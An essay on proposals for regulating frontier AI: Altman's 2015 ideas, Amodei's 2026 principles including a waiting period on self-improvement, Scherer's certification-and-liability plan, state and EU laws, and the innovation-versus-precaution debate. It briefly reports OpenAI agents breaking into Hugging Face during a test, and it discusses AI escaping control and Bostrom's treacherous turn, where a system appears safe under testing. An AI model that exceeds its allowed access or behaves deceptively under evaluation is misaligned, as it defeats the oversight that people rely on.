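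The November 2026 proposal leaves out much of what a law would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to those that did not. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Given Lehane's post, these omissions do not mean that OpenAI opposes enforcement, but Altman had at least named an enforcer in 2015.

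### Amodei's five principles

A few hours before that statement appeared, Amodei, who had read Altman in 2015, published a much more specific plan. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must deliberately slow capability gains without stopping them, which he called "pacing", so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause but proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

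| Altman's scheme, 2015 | Closest match in Amodei's principles, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents |
| Third parties review parts of the code | Government agencies or licensed third parties test every frontier model, and embedded evaluators work inside the company |
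| A person must let self-improving software continue after each round | A new model may not help to improve future models until a waiting period ends |
| Stricter working conditions apply past a checkpoint | A model past a capability threshold may not proceed without matching gains in safety and security |
| The first SMI must obey three operating rules | None |
| Governments fund groups that comply | None |
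| Officials search the world for unknown projects | None |

Altman and Amodei both want outsiders to examine the most capable systems before those systems can do harm, and both treat self-improvement as a special danger. Both would also regulate development itself. Amodei's risk assessments begin when a company starts to train a model, because a system could cause damage inside the company or escape long before any customer uses it.

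Amodei's plan gives officials much more power than Altman's. The government could block a commercial release, as well as training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Altman's agency could have observed progress and imposed working conditions, but he never said that it could refuse permission.

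Amodei's plan also adds evaluators. Altman would have let companies keep their methods secret, but Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees so that they can judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei's model is banking supervision, in which officials work alongside a bank's own staff.

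The word "checkpoint" has also changed meaning. At Altman's checkpoint, work would have continued under stricter conditions. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested a system in September under which a model that reached a defined threshold could not advance or go into use without evidence of specific safety properties. OpenAI's thresholds would work the same way. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough, whereas Altman's original safeguards required them only to follow precautions.

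Under the fifth principle, the law could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block models past certain thresholds. Amodei prefers thresholds, which an agency would set, according to UA.News. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

Congress may soon be more receptive. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, though President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could resist any bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

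### The waiting period

To limit self-improvement, Amodei first has to define it. AI companies have used their models for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and he sees no reason to forbid that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervening or understanding what happened. He calls this "full RSI", says AI cannot yet do it, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try.

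The waiting period is his way of separating the two. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished a model on 1 March, for example, its capability researchers would have to keep using the previous model until 30 April under a 60-day rule. The new model could still help with safety and security work, under narrow exceptions.

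Altman's 2015 rule required a person to act but set no minimum time, so an engineer could have approved each round within a second. Amodei's rule guarantees time for testing, but the requirement to test would have to come from the other principles.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Separately, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

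Critics immediately calculated how short the resulting delay would be. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) put it at 84 days, from six waits of 14 days each. This assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control and that all progress would stop during each wait. Häggström considered both assumptions generous to Anthropic.

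Progress would continue because the previous model would carry on with the research. Gould and Bostock (2026) accounted for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

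Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays to earlier milestones if the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. The median delay was about two months for fully automating AI research, and three and a half to five months for automating nearly all white-collar work. Under the 14-day rule, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

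These estimates are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from very wide ranges of outcomes. A rough check with other data still suggests that the effect is small at present. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If so, a company that used no AI in its research for 14 days would lose about seven days of progress, and one that only went back to its previous model would lose less.

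Waiting could also be valuable even if superintelligence arrived on the same date. Two months of tests might reveal a hidden fault in a new model before the model can pass it on to its successor. This benefit depends on how well the tests work, which none of these calculations measures.

### Closing the gaps

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves an obvious loophole. A company could improve its model in many small steps and claim that none was significant. Three weeks before Amodei's essay, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) described a more detailed design that addressed this. The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last one that completed its wait, so small steps would add up. A developer that claimed its model was exempt and later found that it was not would face a penalty.

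Under this design, the developer would first send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact numbers. Any change to the model would change the hash, so the developer could not test one version and then use another. During a waiting period, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together, take longer to find.

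The rule would let a company keep training the model during the wait. annawang argues that pausing training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and that research ideas would accumulate and be used as soon as training resumed. Because training continues, the version under test may already be out of date by the time it passes.

Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz mainly complains that Amodei's principles lack "teeth". He supports compulsory risk assessments but does not see how a law could specify a report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's law separate from its own safety policy, which suggests that a company might treat a legally required report as paperwork. He has similar doubts about tests, which the major laboratories already run. Under Amodei's principles, however, the government could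 block a model that failed, which partly addresses these doubts.

Lifland supports that power, but expects disputes over each decision because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power without first agreeing whether a model is safe, though such a limit would also slow research on harmless models.

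Häggström objects that Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one unless its competitors must too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, which follows if the danger is as great as he believes. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, in which case a wait that applied only to Anthropic might mostly help less careful competitors. Representative Greg Casar considers any slowdown inadequate. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

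Enforcing even the 14-day rule would require a lot of access. Altman proposed in 2015 that companies periodically demonstrate what their systems can do, but these demonstrations would not reveal whether a company had secretly used a new model for research during the wait. An evaluator would need to see the research to know which model did which work. According to thezvi, companies have so far let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee sees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

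## Matthew Scherer's plan for certification and liability

Altman's 2015 scheme had no penalties, so a company could have ignored it with little consequence. Scherer wanted to make it expensive to avoid the regulator without giving the regulator power to forbid anything. He posted his article, the fullest legal proposal of the period, online on 31 May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in spring 2016. Under his plan, anyone could have built and sold an AI system without permission, but a company would have been harder to sue if its system had passed a government safety review. A company that skipped the review would have had to pay for any harm its system caused.

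Scherer also considered public funding for safety research, which Musk's gift was then supporting privately, but he thought it would not be enough by itself. Companies were investing so much in AI that government grants would be tiny by comparison, and even if the research succeeded, something would still have to make developers use it.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

An AI law has to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear and whether soldiers or police may ever leave a decision to a machine. Scherer wanted elected legislators to settle these questions because they answer to voters, but he did not want them to write technical standards. Legislators learn about new technology mainly from lobbyists and from hearings that few of them attend, and they have little time. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' congressional campaign committee advised new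 members to devote four to five hours a day to fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time party leaders expected them to give to hearings and votes, or to meeting constituents. Legislators can instead delegate the technical work to an agency and keep control of the agency through budgets and hearings, or by taking the power back.

An agency can hire specialists who work on one industry all year. It can set standards before anyone is hurt and investigate on its own initiative, whereas a judge sees only what the two sides present. Scherer still doubted that an AI agency would find the right people. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry. The leading approach to AI had also changed several times in sixty years, so experts on the current systems might be poor judges of the next ones. Federal agencies are also slow. Before issuing a rule,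 they must analyse its effects, get White House approval and invite public comment, and the product may be obsolete by the time they finish.

Courts are good at establishing what happened in one accident, and they have long experience dividing blame among several companies. They are much worse at judging a technology as a whole. Scherer describes an investment program that makes one terrible trade but leaves its client richer overall. The client has no reason to sue, so courts see AI's harms more often than its benefits. Juries also tend to overestimate unfamiliar risks. Lawyers choose the cases that will pay, which might be about driverless cars even if some less visible system is more dangerous. Each side can find an expert to support it. Clear rules may take years to emerge and can differ from one state to the next.

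John Danaher, a law lecturer who discussed the proposal for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), pointed out that someone who fears a catastrophe might welcome courts' tendency to exaggerate risk. But the slowness of courts would still be a disadvantage. He also warned of a "revolving door" through which staff move between an agency and the companies it regulates.

Scherer confined his plan to national government. He thought a treaty was unlikely until countries had their own AI rules or broadly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk.

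### The proposed Act

Scherer called his proposed law the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. In it, the legislature would state the goal of ensuring that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests, and would create an independent agency to be led by a board. The executive would appoint the board's members with the legislature's approval. The board would define AI and revise the definition periodically. The legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines whom the agency can regulate.

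Certification would be voluntary and would work as follows:

1. The company tests its system in a closed environment, under rules set by the agency.
2. It applies for a certificate and hands over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software it used for testing, the results, and anything else that bears on safety.
3. The agency's staff run their own tests.
4. They compare the system with published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. They can certify it for general use, or only for certain settings or with certain precautions.

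The testing rules might forbid a company to test on networked computers, robots, or any system that can handle physical objects. They might also forbid tests above a certain level of computing power. A company that followed the rules would be exempt from the strict liability that otherwise applied to uncertified AI. Under a rule against networked tests, OpenAI would have lost this exemption in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The limit on computing power would be harder to apply now, because testing any frontier model takes a lot of it.

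Scherer wanted a faster procedure for new versions of a certified system, perhaps like the one for generic drugs. That comparison suits ordinary software better than neural networks, because a retrained model can behave quite differently from its predecessor, while a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original.

A company would lose its protection if it sold a certified system to a distributor or retailer without a licence forbidding them to modify it. If the two sides disagreed after an accident about whether the system was still the version the agency had approved, the court would hold a pretrial hearing to find the point at which it had departed from that version. Companies involved before that point would keep their limited liability, and those involved after it would face strict liability.

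This works if a person made the change. But Scherer had also written that a learning system's behaviour depends partly on its experience after it leaves the designer. He does not say whether a system can lose its certification through what it learns. If so, the designer might lose protection without having done anything. Otherwise, the certificate would cover behaviour the agency never tested.

The Act would by default exempt programs that had been in commercial use for a year before it passed, though the agency could set up a separate review for any that seemed dangerous. Whenever someone won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report, as American investigators do after an air accident. This would let the agency learn from its mistakes, but only from those that led to a successful lawsuit.

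### One accident under both rules

Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist and causes $2 million in harm. One company designed the robot's software, another built the robot, and a small delivery firm operates it.

If the agency has certified the system, the cyclist must prove that one of the companies was negligent. If the chance of proving this is 20%, the companies' expected cost is $400,000.

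If the system is uncertified, the cyclist only has to show that it caused the injury. Liability is also "joint and several", so the cyclist can collect the full $2 million from any company in the chain. If the delivery firm has only $100,000, the software designer may have to pay the whole sum and then sue the others for their shares.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must prove | Negligence, and that it caused the injury | That the system caused the injury |
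| Expected cost of one accident | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Expected cost of five accidents | $2 million | $10 million |
| Cost of testing and certification | $3 million | None |
| Total | $5 million | $10 million |

A designer that expects to have five such accidents and pay for all of them saves $5 million by getting the certificate. It would still have a reason to apply if the tests cost up to $8 million. Most companies that can pay for their accidents would rather not sell an uncertified system, so the agency does not have to forbid uncertified systems.

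The same figures show a drawback of the plan. Suppose an extra $4 million sensor would prevent half the accidents. An uncertified company would buy it because it would save $5 million in damages. A certified company would save only $1 million, so it would leave the sensor out unless the agency required it or courts reliably treated its absence as negligence. Certification therefore weakens liability's incentive to prevent accidents, and the agency's tests have to compensate. If those tests are poor, a certified system could be more dangerous than an uncertified one.

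Four in five of the cyclists hit by certified robots would also get no compensation. Scherer wanted victims to be compensated, but his plan makes it harder for victims of certified systems to prove their case than for victims of uncertified ones.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so a start-up with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from five accidents than from one. It would be foolish to spend $3 million on a certificate. Joint and several liability is part of Scherer's answer, though it only works if the start-up needs a wealthy partner. A wealthy manufacturer that put the start-up's uncertified software in its robots could have to pay for all five accidents, so it would have a strong reason to insist on certification.

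Scherer also proposed a fund, paid for by the agency's fees or by Congress, to compensate people who win their case when every company involved is insolvent. The fund would cover only certified systems, so someone injured by a bankrupt start-up's uncertified product could not claim from it, even though damages are most likely to go unpaid in such cases.

Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentions as an alternative, would deal with this more directly. An insurer would have to estimate the risk before the product went on sale, and the company would pay for that risk in its premium. He also mentions treating an AI system as a legal person that owns assets and can be sued, much like the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017. The system would receive a sort of minimum wage to cover the harm it was expected to cause. Both ideas require someone to estimate the harm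 in advance, which is hard for a new kind of system.

None of this works for a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion loses the same amount whether its system does $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody can sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Under his proposal, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. But a catastrophe may happen without such an accident first.

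At the end of his article, Scherer writes that if AI really does pose a catastrophic risk, the country might need something like the approval process for drugs, in which a company cannot sell its product until the agency approves it. So he did not claim that his main plan could handle Bostrom's scenario. Dario Amodei made a similar case in June 2026, using aircraft as his main comparison. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dangers are "clearly here" and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Amodei's later principles also cover training and internal use, which a rule on sales or releases would not.

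### Danaher's objections

Danaher thought the plan clever, but he complained that Scherer had described two problems well and then overlooked them. The agency might have trouble finding developers scattered across many countries. Joint and several liability gives everyone in a commercial supply chain a reason to want certification, but Danaher noted that a loose network of developers may not be trying to make a consumer product. People who publish a powerful model for free have no sales to protect, though the plan could still reach a company that used their model commercially.

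His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the agency's staff will struggle to certify AI systems as safe if the systems do things their designers cannot anticipate. Certificates limited to particular uses would help with ordinary systems, because the staff would only have to consider what could go wrong in one setting, such as a public road or a warehouse. They would help much less with a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would look safest in the agency's closed environment.

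Danaher concluded that the plan was probably better than nothing but that people who feared an existential threat were unlikely to find much value in it. Scherer had largely conceded this by keeping the drug-approval model as a fallback.

### Calo's advisory commission

Ryan Calo had proposed something milder in a paper for the Brookings Institution in September 2014. His Federal Robotics Commission would have advised other agencies and lawmakers, brought experts together and supported research, but would not have approved products or punished anyone. Calo wanted the government to have its own specialists. When some Toyota cars appeared to accelerate by themselves, for example, transport officials had to ask NASA for help examining the electronics.

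An advisory body would avoid some of the difficulties with Scherer's plan. It doesn't need a precise definition of AI, because nobody's liability depends on its advice, and it can start work before officials know what to require. It would also help with the shortage of expertise that worried Scherer. But it cannot make a company hand over source code or test results, so it would learn least about companies that wanted to conceal problems.

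A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, combines the two approaches. According to the California Assembly committee, it would have a federal centre develop voluntary standards, as an advisory body might, and license private auditors. The largest frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors twice a year to check that they were complying with the law.

### The frontier AI laws

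Legislators have so far regulated frontier AI mostly by making developers publish and follow safety plans. The table compares five measures by what triggers them, what they require and who checks the result.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, which can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
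| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents | No compulsory outside audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 1 January 2027 |
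| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, updated each year | An independent auditor, every year | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None, because developers volunteer | None for developers | Private organisations that the state designates | 1 January 2027 |

Europe has the largest fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). That is less than a day's revenue for any company with enough revenue to face the law's full duties.

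SB 53 fines a developer that fails to publish its safety framework, breaks it, makes prohibited deceptive statements or does not report an incident. A developer that follows a poor framework and causes a disaster owes no fine for the disaster. Under Scherer's plan, a company would pay victims an amount that depends on the harm. But fines can deter a company before anyone is hurt, and officials do not have to prove that a particular system caused a particular injury.

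An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the state's attorney general, according to the Assembly committee. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

Illinois kept the idea in SB 315, which would give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary and require it to report any important violations of the law by the developer. State officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The audit would still be narrower than Scherer's certification, because the auditor would check whether a company had complied with the law and followed its own plan, while Scherer's agency would test the system itself.

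### Whether an audit protects a company in California

SB 813 began much closer to Scherer's plan. The May 2025 version would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption was rebuttable, so the victim could still have won with enough evidence that the developer had been careless.

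The bill would have been gentler on developers than Scherer's plan. Scherer would have held uncertified companies liable without proof of negligence, and certified ones liable only if they were negligent. The bill would have left uncertified companies under existing law, which already mostly requires proof of negligence, and given certified ones more protection than that.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree, as opponents of the bill. The sponsor was Fathom, which the committee describes as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the certifying organisations. The bill stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025).

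When the bill came back, it no longer included the presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official summary of each version, shows that legislators first replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission and later dropped the commission too. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Scherer had the same worry about staffing his proposed agency. The final version instead requires an existing state agency to consult outsiders and decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify.

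Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that he also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The state may need to build the profession almost from nothing. Business groups including the Chamber of Commerce called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405.

The final law gives audited companies very little protection. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company can tell the jury about its audit, but the judge does not have to presume anything in its favour. The clause refers to an audit having taken place, not to whether the system passed, so a victim might also use a bad result against the company. The audits cover a company's internal controls for complying with state law and do not certify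 that a model is safe.

The law also does nothing to companies that refuse an audit. It doesn't make them strictly liable, and it says that failing to meet one of its standards is not enough by itself to make a company liable. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the arrangement as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Compared with Scherer's plan, SB 813 provides certifiers but gives companies almost none of the incentive to use them.

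### Liability without certification

Scherer feared that a judge might treat what an AI system learns after its sale as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the original designer of responsibility. Another California law, AB 316, addresses this worry by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

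The defendant can still bring evidence on causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. DLA Piper (2025) notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret the ban. A company could no longer blame the AI, but it might still argue that no reasonable designer could have foreseen what the AI would do.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make such cases easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a victim had shown that a company was at fault, the court would also have presumed that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output, unless the company disproved it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.

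A more general European law now serves part of the same purpose. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on defective products, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker must pay for injury or damage to property even if it was careful, but the victim has to show that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim has shown that it is likely.

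This is closer to Scherer's strict liability than anything in the American laws above, though certification does not reduce a maker's liability. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover the scattered volunteers Danaher worried about. If a company builds the volunteers' software into a product it sells, the victim can claim compensation from the company.

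## What regulation would cost, and who would write the rules

Altman and Scherer wanted to prevent harm that AI might do, but opponents of regulation asked lawmakers to also count the harm that rules might do. If a slow approval process keeps safer driverless cars off the road for a year, some people die in crashes that those cars would have avoided. Nobody can identify these people, and their families can't sue the regulator. The family of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, by contrast, knows whom to blame and can sue. Politicians therefore hear much more about the dangers of a new technology than about the harm caused by delaying it.

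### The cost of alarm

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought talk of doom would do damage even before anyone passed a law. It would frighten the public and politicians, who would then cut research funding or restrict the work. In a June report on what it called myths about AI, ITIF (2016) warned that slower development would mean lower growth in incomes, slower progress in health care and the environment, and worse goods and services. It described AI systems as tools no different from shovels or tractors. That comparison assumes that AI systems would not resist being switched off, which Bostrom disputed.

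ITIF held a public debate on superintelligence on 30 June 2015. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists the speakers as Atkinson, Stuart Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin. Their guesses about when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity* (2015). They disagreed less about what to do. Atkinson accepted that safety work should start at once, and Veloso wanted more money for it. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat* quotes Soares as saying that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'". Atkinson's main complaint was about publicity, because he feared that dwelling on doomsday scenarios could cut off research funding or create a backlash that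 halted progress.

Atkinson was less conciliatory that winter. On 21 December ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms. The ten nominees also included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and states that had banned red light cameras. ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the "alarmists" had won with 27% of a public vote. Atkinson said that he did not consider Musk or Hawking themselves Luddites, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk.

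In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), Russell and Max Tegmark answered the nomination before the vote had finished. They said they wanted to keep AI research going, which accidents could threaten by destroying public confidence in it. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to humanity to protect their funding, and pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of public alarm. Their largest example was the $1 billion promised to OpenAI, most of which never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that as a non-profit it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Russell and Tegmark were still right that investment was rising, and it has since grown far beyond anything either side discussed.

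The history of AI funding also offers little support for Atkinson on this point. Funding had collapsed twice, in the 1970s and again a decade later, both times because researchers had promised far more than they delivered. His argument is stronger when applied to rules, which can delay a technology even while investors are enthusiastic.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, of the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had a general principle for such cases. He called it permissionless innovation. People may try new technologies and business models by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, applied it to AI. (This is Raymond Russell, not Stuart.) Their case against acting in advance, which draws on the political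 scientist Aaron Wildavsky, runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials who regulate before any harm occurs have to guess which uses of a technology will be dangerous.
2. They often guess wrong, and they compensate with broad prohibitions.
3. Broad prohibitions also stop some uses that would have made people safer.
4. Developers learn to make a technology safe largely by using it and correcting their mistakes, so a prohibition also stops them from learning.
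5. Governments should therefore deal with problems as they appear, mainly by enforcing existing law.

Their best example is the driverless car. They cite a Mercatus estimate that if regulation slowed the introduction of driverless cars by 5%, an additional 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years. A 10% delay would lead to 34,600 additional deaths over 33 years, and a 25% delay to 112,400 over 40 years, so deaths rise faster than the delay. These projections depend on driverless cars preventing most of the crashes that human drivers cause, which nobody could verify in 2017. But if the cars are even moderately safer than human drivers, a cautious regulator can cause many deaths without noticing.

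The estimate is a good argument against making a carmaker wait years for approval. Because it concerns a product with a known purpose, it is a weaker argument against rules on training the most capable general models, unless those rules would also delay cars and medicines.

Thierer and colleagues also compared the American and European internet industries. In the 1990s the Clinton administration left online business largely unregulated, while the European Union adopted a restrictive privacy directive. By 2015, eleven of the twenty leading internet companies were American, nine were from China, Japan and South Korea, and none were from the EU. China's presence on the list counts against the argument that light regulation explains the difference, because its government controlled the internet much more tightly than Europe's did. Thierer and colleagues themselves report that many economists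 attribute much of the gap between America and Europe to culture, since European entrepreneurs are more afraid of failure.

### What anyone has measured

Later research supports part of the European comparison. The EU's stricter privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that venture investment in EU technology companies then fell relative to investment in American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Those are large costs, though some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

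Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for an AI law, and the duties in the main AI laws have applied for less than two years. AI companies in California have continued to raise enormous sums since SB 53 took effect, but they might have raised more without it. SB 53 is also a poor test because many developers already published the kind of safety plans it requires. A licensing system could cost far more than SB 53.

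### When the first harm is irreversible

Permissionless innovation assumes that people can correct mistakes after seeing them. The precautionary principle is the opposite default, that people should act against a possible harm before they have proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as one reason for it. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (July 2017), like Musk, wrote that safety rules usually follow disasters, and added that many people would rather not learn about AI through one.

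Asbestos killed many people, but the survivors could still ban it. Trial and error wouldn't work in Bostrom's scenario, because no one could recover from the first serious error.

The precautionary principle would forbid almost everything if it were applied to every risk, including many precautions. Keeping driverless cars off the road, for example, also risks irreversible harm, because people may die in crashes that the cars would have prevented. LSE's *Risky Business* describes a narrower version, proposed by Read and colleagues, in which precaution overrides other considerations only if the possible harm would spread through the whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would cover local accidents. The narrower principle would therefore call for special caution with an AI that might escape human control, but not with a delivery robot.

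Thierer accepts a similar-sounding exception. In Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he writes that governments may ban something when they can show that the risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He thinks it is reasonable to restrict private possession of uranium, but not to ban all new AI because of a "Terminator scenario". He is more willing to accept permits, like those for drugs and large aircraft, than outright bans.

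Thierer and the supporters of precaution disagree mainly about probability. Thierer wants evidence that the catastrophe is likely and close, while Read and colleagues would act on a much smaller chance because the loss would be total. For example, a rule that caused 112,400 deaths, like the longest delay to driverless cars, would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 70,000, counting only the about 8 billion people now alive.

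Almost any restriction would pass that calculation if its supporters could simply assert that it lowered the risk by one in 70,000, a change too small for anyone to measure. Thierer's demand for evidence is a reasonable protection against this. But a legislature that insists on proof of a high risk may get it only when a dangerous system already exists, so it would do better to ask whether a particular rule would work on the systems that worry people. The cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends could include that question.

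### Regulating uses and leaving research alone

Oren Etzioni offered a compromise in his *New York Times* article of September 2017, which The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints. He argued that governments should regulate the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of driverless cars, rather than try to rein in a field that nobody can define. He rejected slowing research, partly because he thought China would then overtake the United States. Yet despite his reputation as a sceptic, he opposed AI weapons and wanted every system to have an "impregnable 'off switch'" and courts to reject the excuse that an AI did something its owner could not understand or anticipate.

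The compromise has practical advantages. Regulators of cars, medicines and banks already exist and can recognize harm in their own fields, so they can act on a dangerous product without deciding whether it is intelligent. A start-up working on a harmless game would not need permission.

In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), two of the field's leaders, shared Etzioni's emphasis on systems in use but proposed no law. They urged computer scientists to concentrate on five risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, mistakes when control passes between a person and a machine (as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot), the effect of automation on jobs and wealth, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine takes an instruction too literally. For example, a passenger who asks a driverless car to reach the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to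 drive at 125 miles an hour.

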